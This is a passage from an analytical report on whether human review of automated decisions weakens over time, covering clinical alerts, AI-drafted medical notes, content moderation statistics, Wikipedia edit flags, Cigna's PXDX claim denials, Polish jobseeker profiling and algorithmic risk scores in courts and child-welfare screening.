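However, the number of alerts also rose after the first year, and the company that supplied the rules updated them monthly. Poor new rules would increase both alerts and overrides. Cha and colleagues found no evidence of a significant change in the rules but couldn't exclude one. Their measure also doesn't distinguish a doctor who read an alert and disagreed with it from one who never read it.

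### Tired of one alert, or swamped by many

Two American studies tested more directly whether people stop responding to an alert because they have seen it before. They reached opposite answers.

Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, tracked how 178 physicians responded over 36 weeks to alerts that a patient might qualify for a particular clinical trial. According to Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*, they responded to about 50% of the alerts at first and 35% at the end. The response rate fell by 2.7% every two weeks before leveling off. Ancker and colleagues cite the 2.7% as a weekly figure, but a weekly decline of that size would have taken the rate below 20%.

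Referrals to the trial fell much faster, from about 33% to 9%. Physicians were still answering the alert but seldom referring patients. Fatigue could explain that, but so could a shrinking supply of suitable patients, because a physician who has already asked a patient about the trial has nothing left to do when the alert returns. Embi and Leonard randomly assigned physicians to receive the alerts, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because the decline was measured over time among physicians who all received them.

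Ancker and colleagues tried to distinguish desensitization to a familiar alert from overload by too many alerts. They used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, covering 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,203 drug alerts. If clinicians were becoming desensitized, they should accept a new reminder most often in its first months. Six new reminders had enough data to test this. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly fell, and the other three showed no clear pattern.

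The evidence for overload was stronger. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits made no difference, which suggests that the overload came from the reminders rather than from a busy schedule.

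Repeats may be partly a result of clinicians ignoring reminders, as well as a cause. A reminder to order a blood test is less likely to return once somebody has ordered the test, so clinicians who ignore reminders will get more repeats and, because the old reminders remain open, more reminders per visit. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another, so their results can't separate this effect from fatigue. Clinicians overrode 87.9% of later reminders for a patient when they had overridden the first, and 51.9% when they had accepted it. Some of the gap must reflect stable differences among patients and clinicians, since a reminder that was wrong for a patient in March is often still wrong in June.

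The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Ancker and colleagues estimated slopes for six reminders, ranging from +0.16 to −0.34 per month. In models of the kind they used, a slope of −0.06 means a fall of about 6% a month, roughly the decline that Embi and Leonard found. Six slopes that scattered couldn't have ruled out a decline of that size.

The starting points also differed. Physicians initially answered half of the trial alerts, whereas the typical clinician in New York accepted about 19% of reminders and received around three per visit. Clinicians there may have treated each new reminder like the old ones from its first day, so that acceptance was never high enough to decline much. The typical clinician also received about a thousand drug alerts a year and accepted almost none, so acceptance of those could hardly fall further. Even if the override rate for drug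 alerts stayed flat for years, that would not show that the safeguard was holding up.

Hospitals that removed useless alerts saw lower override rates, but a lower rate doesn't prove that clinicians paid more attention to the alerts that remained. Ancker and colleagues mention a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts. The rate could fall that much with no change in attention. If pharmacists override 930 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removes 500 that they always override, they will override 430 of the remaining 500, which is 86%. Topaz and colleagues report a larger difference for the most severe drug-interaction alerts. Clinicians overrode 66% of them at one hospital and none at another that sorted its alerts by severity. But the second hospital's software did not let clinicians continue without giving up one of the two drugs, so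 the rate of zero is not evidence that they paid more attention.

### Why an override is not an error

The rules behind allergy alerts are often wrong about the patient. In Alabama, 70% of the alerts concerned a drug that the patient had already received, and in 52% of all alerts, the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues suggest that a hospital might safely suppress this large group of alerts, presuming that the patients tolerated the drug. But a record that a patient received a drug doesn't prove that the patient tolerated it, and some of those earlier doses were probably also given after someone overrode an alert without thinking about it.

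Reviewers have to examine overrides one by one to find out how many are justified. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of alert overrides, most of which had done this. Typically, a group of pharmacists, physicians or nurses wrote criteria for each kind of alert, based on guidelines and earlier publications. Reviewers then compared the clinician's stated reason with the patient's chart. For example, if a doctor had kept a high dose and written that she would monitor the patient, the reviewers checked whether monitoring was an acceptable response.

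The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4%, in a study of doses for patients with kidney problems, to 100%. It was 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. Even two studies that were both set in intensive care units found 0% and 84%. Reviewers within a study usually agreed very well, which shows that they applied the same criteria consistently, but another hospital's criteria might have given a different answer.

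An override can also be appropriate even if the clinician never read the alert. If most allergy alerts are useless, a doctor who dismisses all of them unread will still make mostly appropriate overrides. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, summarizes a study of more than 150,000 allergy alerts in which clinicians overrode 81% of those for hospital patients. Independent reviewers judged more than 96% of the overrides in the study appropriate. These figures don't show how many of the justified alerts clinicians acted on, which is the counterpart of the catch rate.

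If exactly 4% of overrides are inappropriate, clinicians who override 81% of 1,000 alerts wrongly dismiss about 32 and heed 190. Even if all 190 were justified, these clinicians acted on only about 85% of the justified alerts. Clinicians who override 98.9%, as in Alabama, would wrongly dismiss about 40 and heed 11, so they acted on at most 22%. The share of overrides that are appropriate is the same in both groups, so it doesn't show that the second group dismisses most of the justified alerts.

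Masud and colleagues cite research linking inappropriate overrides to a sixfold increase in the risk of an adverse drug event. For allergy alerts, Légat and colleagues found only one study of patient outcomes, in which adverse drug events did not often follow an override.

None of the multi-year series includes a yearly grading of the overrides. Topaz and colleagues checked no patient charts, and Cha and colleagues had no override reasons to examine. Their data show that clinicians heeded fewer alerts over the years, but it is still unknown whether they also missed more of the justified ones.

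### Imaging, risk prediction and the colonoscopy study

For AI that reads scans or predicts which patients will deteriorate, no published series seems to track even how often the same clinicians agree with the system, month by month over a year or more.

The best-known study of change after the introduction of medical AI measured how well doctors perform when the AI is switched off, not how well they review its suggestions. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published it in 2025 as *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the live video. Four Polish centers introduced it at the end of 2021, and from then on the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had the AI's help.

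Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

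The result matters for review because a doctor who checks an AI's marks must still notice growths that the AI fails to mark. But the study compared different patients in two periods, and the AI was not the only change between them. Doctors performed 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including 734 with AI, so they may have been more rushed in the later period.

The examinations with AI are another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, which is also below the 28.4% they had found unaided before AI was introduced. If doctors had only lost unaided skill, one would expect the AI to make up for it. Heavier workloads or patients with fewer growths could have lowered detection rates both with and without AI. But the gap between 25.3% and 28.4% is small enough to be chance, so this argument weakens the case for lost skill without refuting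 it.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over 2,000 procedures. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for the marks and searched less actively on days without them. A change of habit might reverse within days or weeks, but lost skill would take practice to rebuild. A longer study could tell the two apart by following doctors through several months without the AI.

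### Edits to AI-drafted notes and messages

Many clinicians now use software that records conversations with patients and drafts the visit notes. Clinicians are supposed to correct each draft before signing it, and the software can count their changes automatically. Edits are therefore an attractive measure of review, and a falling edit rate would be the counterpart of a rising acceptance rate.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used this kind of AI to create 7,545 notes in two months of 2024. The vendor supplied edit counts for 960 of the notes. The median note had 9% of its words changed, and physicians signed 14.9% of the notes unchanged. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

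The physicians also graded 356 drafts. They found omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5%, and they rated errors in 5.3% as a serious risk to the patient if uncorrected. If unedited notes contained such errors as often as the rest, about 60 of the 7,545 notes would have entered the record unedited with a serious error. The real number could be lower, because physicians presumably leave good drafts alone, and they had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they graded. It could also be higher, because they graded drafts of their own visits and couldn't report errors they had overlooked.

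The number of words a physician changes in an AI draft is a poor measure of whether they caught its errors. One draft wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes, and deleting that claim changes only a few words. Much heavier editing can be stylistic. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) reports that clinicians mostly delete, condense and reorganize the drafts. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians whose work draws more billing and legal scrutiny described putting more effort into correcting errors and restoring missing details. They edited the diagnosis and plan section most, where a mistake is likely to matter most. Tracking edits to that section alone would be more informative than tracking edits to the whole note.

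Taylor and colleagues propose tracking the shares of unedited and heavily edited notes over time as an early sign that physicians' vigilance is changing. Like an acceptance rate, either share would also change if the vendor improved the software. Two months of data can provide only a baseline, not a trend. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that editing is rarely measured for these systems. It also cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

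AI-drafted replies to patients' messages show a similar gap. In a 16-week Dutch study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 replies. They started from the AI's draft in 58% of cases, but only a quarter of all replies kept more than 10% of its text. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also describes low use of drafts in real clinics, where nearly all of them needed editing. So clinicians in these early trials were not simply sending whatever the AI wrote. But clinicians who edit drafts can still miss errors. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts. Clinicians also often found the drafts in the early trials unhelpful, and better drafts would give them less reason to read closely.

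The longest follow-up of AI-drafted notes comes from 14 emergency departments in Virginia. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians spent a median of 19.2 minutes editing an AI-drafted note and 18.4 minutes revising one they had written themselves. Clinicians who signed drafts unread would have needed far less time. During the main study, which ended in June 2025, the typical user relied on the AI for 16% of their notes. By early 2026, 77% of active users relied on it for more than 40% of their notes.

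That growth complicates any later comparison, because clinicians may have first used the AI for visits with a clear story and only later for confusing or interrupted ones. Drafts from those later visits would need more correction even if reviewers were just as careful as before. The 2026 follow-up counted how much clinicians used the tool but did not measure editing time again, so we don't know whether they still spend 19 minutes on a draft after a year of signing them.

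## What content moderation records show

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to publish content moderation figures twice a year. Few companies that use coding agents or clinical AI have a comparable duty. Moderation would be one of the easiest places to track changes in human review if these figures included more about the people who check the automated systems' work, but they mostly measure the systems themselves.

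### From score to re-check

Moderation typically begins with a classifier or language model, which scores how likely each post is to break a rule. The system removes posts that score above an upper cut-off, leaves up those below a lower one, and sends the rest to moderators. If the platform lowers the upper cut-off from 95% to 85%, the system removes every post that scores between the two without human review. Moderators may review the remaining posts as carefully as before, but they now decide fewer of the removals. They also never see harmful posts that score below the lower cut-off, unless somebody reports them.

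A moderator reviewing a queued post may see only the post, or she may also see the model's score and the rule it suggests applying. If she sees "hate speech, 82%", she knows the model's answer before she reads the post. Her review is nominal if she would have confirmed any label the model gave.

She also has to decide within a time target, which favors confirming the label if confirming takes one click and rejecting requires choosing another rule from a menu. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions.

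Finally, a senior reviewer re-checks a sample of decisions. If she can see the model's label and the first moderator's decision, she may confirm both out of habit. Hiding them helps, but Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that she learned the same rulebook as the moderator and shares its blind spots. They work at Meta and describe an industry in which automated systems decide almost every post within their scope unless the law requires a person to, and people mostly grade samples of those decisions.

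In that arrangement, the re-check is the main human judgment left, and the published quality figure rises as graders become less careful. Suppose 5% of a system's removals are wrong. Graders who notice 90% of the errors will report that 95.5% of removals were correct. If they notice only half, they will report 97.5%.

### What the platforms publish

Platforms send an entry for each moderation decision to a public database and also publish summary reports. Since July 2025, the reports have had to follow a common template, which requires three figures for automated removals. Accuracy is the share of all the system's decisions that were right, precision is the share of its removals that were right, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that it removed. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first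 set of these figures, for the second half of 2025.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's accuracy can round to 100% even though its system misses almost half of the rule-breaking posts, because nearly all posts are harmless. If 100 posts in a million break a rule, and the system removes 52 of them along with two harmless ones, it classifies 99.995% of posts correctly. YouTube's recall is so low that the company may have calculated it differently from the others. For ads, YouTube reported 99.96%.

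The template does not ask for the same figures for moderators. The closest thing to a record of human review is a database field in which the platform marks each decision as fully, partially or not automated. A decision may be marked partially automated whether the moderator weighed the model's label carefully or accepted it without checking.

The database field that records whether a decision was automated is unreliable. Facebook and Instagram marked none of their decisions as fully automated, although their summary reports describe extensive automated moderation. Pinterest marked about 99% of its decisions as partially automated but reported very high levels of solely automated moderation elsewhere. X reported making nearly all of its decisions without automation and on the same day that users posted the content, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. These mismatches may come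 from different readings of the rules, but an outsider who relied on the database would attribute to people some decisions that the platforms elsewhere report as automated.

Platforms and regulators met at the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* on December 2, 2026, to discuss such inconsistencies and other problems with the data.

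### Successive reports from TikTok and Instagram

TikTok's reports show human review shrinking, but their template changed partway through the series. The right-hand column covers the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

| | Before the common template | Under the common template |
|---|---|---|
| Items removed in six months | 21.2 million (late 2024), 27.8 million (early 2025) | 112 million, then 104 million |
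| Removed by automation | 62% (2023), 80% (2024) | 93.8%, then 94.1% |
| Reported as correct | 99.12% (late 2024), 99.2% (early 2025) | 97.6% (late 2025) |
| Moderators for the EU | 6,287 (late 2023), 6,354 (early 2024) | 3,674, then 3,738 |

Most of the fourfold jump in removals probably comes from a change in what TikTok counted. The 112 million items included comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. The new total also covers ads and product listings. The earlier automation figures, from TikTok (2024), covered only videos. If comments are easier to moderate automatically than videos, adding them would have raised the automated share even with no change in how TikTok moderated videos.

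The apparent fall in correctness is no more informative. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) calls the 99.2% an "accuracy rate" without defining it. The later 97.6% is the system's precision, and its accuracy by the template's definition was 91.8%. TikTok (2023) said it judged its automated moderation by the outcomes of users' appeals. If the company still calculated accuracy that way in early 2025, every wrongly removed video whose owner didn't appeal counted as a correct removal.

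The number of moderators is easier to compare, unless the template also changed how TikTok counts them. *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024) gives 6,354 for the first half of 2024, and Social Media Today gives 3,738 for the first half of 2026, a fall of 41%. The law permits such cuts. According to *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, the Act sets no specific rules on moderation resources, though qualified staff must ensure that complaints are handled fairly.

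A company that openly removes people from most decisions reduces human review, but doesn't make the remaining review nominal. TikTok's reports don't show whether the remaining moderators are more or less careful than before. Even moderators' error rates would be hard to compare across these years, because automation takes over the clear cases and leaves people the ambiguous ones.

A more basic problem with Instagram's early reports is that the categories of removed content don't add up to the stated totals. In *From Reports to Reality* (2025), Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn checked the first four reports and found a gap of 71.4 million items in the first and about 148,000 in the fourth. A trend calculated from the first report could easily be an artifact of this error.

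### Appeals and reversals

Users can appeal a platform's decision, and when the platform reverses it, the platform admits a mistake. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally since the Act took effect. People appeal only a fraction of decisions and are more likely to do so when they feel wronged, so the 30% figure can't be taken as the error rate for all moderation decisions.

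A reversal rate depends on how often the first decision was wrong, who appealed, and how well the second reviewer judged the appeal. The first decision may have been made by a machine, a moderator or both. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 3% of the removals are wrong. Users appeal half of the wrong removals and 2% of the correct ones. The second reviewers grant 80% of the justified appeals and 10% of the unjustified ones. The reversal rate is then about 41%, and the table shows three changes that would each lower it to about 25%.

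| What happened | Wrong removals | Appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30,000 | 34,400 | 13,940 | 41% |
| Fewer removals were wrong | 11,000 | 25,280 | 6,378 | 25% |
| Appealing became easier | 30,000 | 76,200 | 20,220 | 27% |
| Second reviewers began to reject appeals by habit | 30,000 | 34,400 | 8,470 | 25% |

In the third row, 60% of wrongly treated users appeal, and 6% of the others do. This can happen in practice, since the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes promises to make complaint systems on Facebook and Instagram easier to reach. In the last row, reviewers grant only half of the justified appeals and 5% of the unjustified ones. Their review has gotten worse, but a platform could present the lower reversal rate as evidence of better moderation.

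Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison propose a more modest use of reversals, as a minimum count of wrong removals. If a platform reverses 47,000 of a million removals because the original decisions were wrong, then at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, even if the people who appealed were unrepresentative. A platform that had promised an error rate of at most 3% would have missed its target. That conclusion would be wrong only if more than 36.2% of the reversals were undeserved, for example because the platform restored posts as a goodwill gesture.

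A small number of reversals, on the other hand, does not show that moderation is accurate, because a platform can reduce the number by granting fewer appeals. The method also needs a target to test, and the Digital Services Act does not require platforms to set one. To apply the method to human review, a platform would have to count reversals of moderators' removals separately from reversals of fully automated removals. A rising minimum could then reveal worse decisions by moderators, but only if the second reviewers had stayed alert.

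Appeals against removals also don't cover harmful posts that a platform left up. Some of those cases reach outside bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Courthouse News reports that the center reviewed more than 1,400 refusals to remove reported hate speech between April 2025 and March 2026 and overturned 70% of them. But users chose which cases to bring, and eligible disputes of all kinds grew ninefold over the year, so a change in the center's overturn rate would be a poor measure of change in the platforms' moderation.

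### When Wikipedia's editors see a flag

Unlike the platforms, Wikipedia publishes a record of each edit and what other editors did about it. A machine-learning system called ORES scores how likely an edit is to be damaging. Editors who use a particular filter see a colored flag beside any edit whose score passes a set threshold. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, used these thresholds to estimate the effect of the flags in 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020.

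They compared edits that scored just above a threshold with edits that scored just below it. Both groups should be almost equally damaging, but only edits above the threshold are flagged, so the flag probably causes any jump at the threshold in how often people undo edits. The table gives approximate estimates of the share of edits in the English edition that another user undid within 48 hours.

| Flag | Just below the threshold | Just above it |
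|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging" | 6% | 17% |
| "Likely damaging" | 25% | 47% |
| "Very likely damaging" | 73% | 80% |

The first two jumps are large, with a flag nearly doubling or tripling the chance that somebody would undo an edit of about the same quality. The third jump is the least reliable because bots in some editions automatically undo edits at that threshold.

The jumps could mean that editors deferred to the flag, or that the flag led them to open edits they would otherwise have skipped and judge them for themselves. TeBlunthuis and colleagues have some evidence for the second reading. They counted how often a third person restored an edit that someone had undone, a sign that undoing it was a mistake. If editors had followed the flags blindly, these restorations should have become more common. Among edits by people without an account, they became slightly rarer at the two higher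 thresholds, falling from 3.1% to 2.8% and from 3.3% to 2.9%. But the third person may have seen the same flag, and the count leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

The flags also changed whose edits people undid. Just below the "likely damaging" threshold, editors undid 34% of edits by people without an account and 16% of those by registered users. Just above it, the figures were 50% and 45%. Editors seem to have been treating a missing account as a warning sign, and the flag drew their attention to registered users whose edits scored just as badly.

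Editors with limited time may have concentrated on flagged edits and looked at fewer of those below the threshold, which would also have widened the gap between the two groups. A before-and-after comparison could have shown whether this happened, but TeBlunthuis and colleagues found that the rate at which people undo edits varied too much over time to measure the overall change.

The study pools its data over the whole period, so it doesn't show whether editors came to depend on the flags more. The same method could show this by estimating the jump at each threshold separately for every quarter, following the same editors. A growing jump would mean that the flags influenced editors more, and a simultaneous rise in disputed reversals would suggest that editors were using less of their own judgment.

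The closest recent experiments on AI labels did not use working moderators or follow people over months of use. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's top two answers did 17 percentage points better on questions the model got right, but did not clearly improve on those it got wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that human raters became more accurate when shown the AI's search results and selected evidence, but not with most other kinds of AI assistance.

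### The missing series

No platform appears to publish how often its moderators agree with the model, or how that rate changes with a moderator's length of service or hours on shift. The companies almost certainly have the data, because their review tools have to record who made the decision on each post and when. Their summary reports already include moderators' qualifications and languages.

Agreement alone would have the same weakness as any acceptance rate, since it also rises when the model improves. To reveal erosion, platforms would need to publish at least the catch rate and the false-rejection rate every quarter for two groups of moderators, such as those in their first six months and those with more than a year of experience. To calculate these rates, experts would grade a random sample of posts that moderators had decided with the model's label on screen. The experts would see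 neither the label nor the moderator's decision. Quality checks that use items with known answers could supply similar figures.

The platform would also have to publish the number of posts graded and the model version, and track the same moderators from quarter to quarter. If it recorded how long each moderator had been on shift, it could split the same sample into early and late hours without grading more posts.

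If a group's catch rate is around 80%, the experts need about 250 wrong labels to measure it to within five percentage points. If one label in ten is wrong, they have to grade 2,500 posts per group, or 5,000 a quarter. TikTok reports that people were involved in about six million of its removals in the first half of 2026.

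## Investigations and studies of courts, welfare offices and insurers

Social media platforms choose most of what the public learns about their moderators. Some of the best evidence about insurers and welfare offices, however, comes from records they never meant to release, such as an internal spreadsheet or a secret scoring formula.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system that the US health insurer Cigna uses to deny some claims. Cigna lists the conditions for which it will cover each test or treatment, and an algorithm flags claims that don't match the list. In many states, a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees said Cigna's doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at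 a time".

Company documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that average, they could have spent five minutes each on at most 0.4% of the claims, or about 1,200 in 300,000, even if they had spent no time on the rest.

The number of claims per doctor points to the same conclusion without timing data. According to the company's spreadsheet, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February. If she had worked eight hours every weekday and done nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim.

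Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. It did not respond to detailed questions about the spreadsheet. The Hospitalist reports that two Cigna members later sued in federal court in California, alleging that the company had failed to review claims as thoroughly and fairly as state rules require.

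The 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that the review was nominal, but it doesn't show how many denials were wrong. Many may have followed Cigna's coverage rules. In at least one case, Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

Appeals can't supply the missing error rate, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX denial. Even if all of those appeals had succeeded, they would have exposed about 15,000 wrong denials out of 300,000. ProPublica also reported that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorize a procedure in advance, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. Those were different plans and a different kind of decision, so the 80% is a poor guide to PXDX.

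The case is also poor evidence of erosion, because review under PXDX seems to have been nominal from the start. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team developed the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed its denials, and that requiring individual review would be an "administrative hassle". Cost may explain the lack of review. In 2014, Cigna calculated that adding a nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which a nurse screens and a doctor reviews, can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so on those figures real review would have cost more than the denials saved.

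### An override rate that leaves out the workarounds

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job offices used a formula to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. A counselor interviewed each person and filled in a 24-question form, and software scored each answer from 0 to 8 points. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that a total above 22 put someone in the second profile, which had the widest choice of programs. A total above 59 put them in the third, which in practice excluded people from most programs. They estimate that this exclusion may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year.

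The counselor made the final decision, but had to give a reason only if she disagreed with the software. The most often quoted figure is that counselors changed well under 1% of the results. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) gives a share below 4%.

Job offices rarely overrode the profiling tool, even though many were dissatisfied with it. *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska, 2020) reports a 2016 ministry survey of 327 job offices, in which 44.6% said that profiling did not help them direct assistance better and 80.1% wanted the rules changed. The EDPS attributes the rarity of overrides to excessive workloads, poor training and unclear guidance on when to intervene, among other things. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

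The override rate also misses disagreement when a counselor changes an answer rather than the recommended profile. Suppose a person scores 62 points, four of them because she said she registered mainly to get health insurance. If the counselor instead records that she wants help finding work, which scores zero, her total falls to 58 and she moves from the third profile to the second. The log then shows that the counselor accepted the software's recommendation.

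HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) describes some clerks who treated the computer's answer as final, others who treated it as one part of a broader assessment, and others who adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. The clerks who adjusted profiles weren't deferring blindly to the computer, though they weren't necessarily reviewing its answer well.

Errors in this system are hard to define because the ministry had tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others, without statistically analyzing what those people needed. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that unemployed people had trouble understanding some of the questions in most of the offices it inspected, and that this could have led to unsuitable profiles. Counselors therefore probably had mistakes to correct, but nobody counted the mistakes, so the share that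 counselors caught is unknown.

Flaszyńska writes that profiling became a routine procedure over time, which is the closest the Polish evidence comes to a claim of erosion. The override figures do not form a yearly series that could test that claim. The population also changed, because people who were easier to place found jobs as the economy recovered, and the third profile's share grew.

The ministry had kept the formula secret, arguing that unemployed people would manipulate their answers, but it lost in court on this point to the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group. In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling rules, and the government abolished the system the following year. The ruling concerned where the law had to specify the personal data that offices collected, so it did not establish that the counselors' review was nominal.

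### Where people kept overriding

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider an algorithm's risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied the law's effects using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges significantly changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Both changes eroded over time as judges moved away from the algorithm's recommendations and returned to their previous habits.

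The judges did not follow the score more closely each year, so familiarity with a tool does not always make people defer to it more. However, a judge who sets the same bail for a charge as she did before 2011 may be dismissing the score out of habit, as many doctors dismiss drug alerts.

Stevenson's result is good evidence against a universal drift toward automation bias, but it doesn't show that judges caught the score's mistakes. It would be hard to find out whether they did, because nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have missed court or committed a crime if released.

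A study of a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, comes closer to measuring whether people notice errors. Screeners there decide which reports the county should investigate. Since 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from administrative records. At the highest scores, a screener needs a supervisor's approval to leave a report uninvestigated.

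A technical fault caused the model to display some wrong scores for a time. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and with the screeners' decisions. The screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

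The fault accidentally put errors into live casework, much as a planted-error test would. Still, screeners could be less likely to follow wrong recommendations than correct ones and review fairly weakly. For example, screeners who followed 80% of correct recommendations and 60% of wrong ones would fit the finding, but they would catch only 40% of the wrong ones and reject 20% of the correct ones. The study also covers only the tool's early years, so it doesn't show whether screeners still noticed errors after five or ten.

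### The conditions that differ

A hotline screener has heard what the caller alleges, while the model's score comes from older records about the family, so she can notice when the score doesn't fit the call. According to former colleagues, Cigna's doctors approved denials without seeing the patient's records, so they had nothing to compare with the algorithm's answer. More time would not have helped them much unless they also opened the file.

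Independent information isn't enough to make reviewers override a system. Polish counselors met the people they were profiling and could learn things the questionnaire left out, yet they seldom changed the result openly. They had heavy workloads and might have had to defend an override to a manager. Time per case and the burden of disagreeing are easy to confuse here, because writing a justification also takes time.

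People can still review suggestions properly when disagreeing takes an extra step. Allegheny's screeners overrode wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval, and a supervisor who is willing to listen may even improve the decision. The risk to proper review seems greater when managers discourage disagreement or reward speed. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared. The EDPS describes a similar problem in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used income data to find supposed welfare overpayments from 2016 to 2019. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but their performance targets favored the number of notices over accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review.

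People may also review differently when they expect to answer for the result. Kentucky's judges are elected, and a judge who releases a defendant may face public blame if that person commits a serious crime. She is harder to blame for detaining someone who would have been harmless. This gives her a reason to resist recommendations to release defendants, but it could also make her reject good ones.

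Naming a reviewer on a decision creates little accountability if the organization wants her to approve it. Cigna's denial letters carried a doctor's signature, but the patient bore the consequences of a wrong denial. Green (2022) warns that human oversight can let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms do. Green would require an agency to present evidence that its proposed oversight works, and to obtain democratic approval, before it adopts an algorithm.

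*How Context Matters*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), argues that research on overreliance has concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected their working conditions. Drawing on the Polish case, it identifies policy, organization, professional standards and technology as influences on how caseworkers oversee an algorithm. The other cases fit this account, but they differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much each condition matters. Independent information seems the most important, because without it a reviewer can't recognize an error however much time and authority she has.

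More overriding isn't always better, even when the reviewer is well informed. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) considers an algorithm that assigns jobseekers to programs by their predicted risk of staying unemployed. The people at highest risk may not be the ones a program would help most, so a caseworker can have a good reason to override even a perfectly accurate prediction. Since an override may reflect a different goal rather than a mistake in the score, an audit has to establish which goal the caseworker was pursuing.

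### Why public cases are not a fair sample

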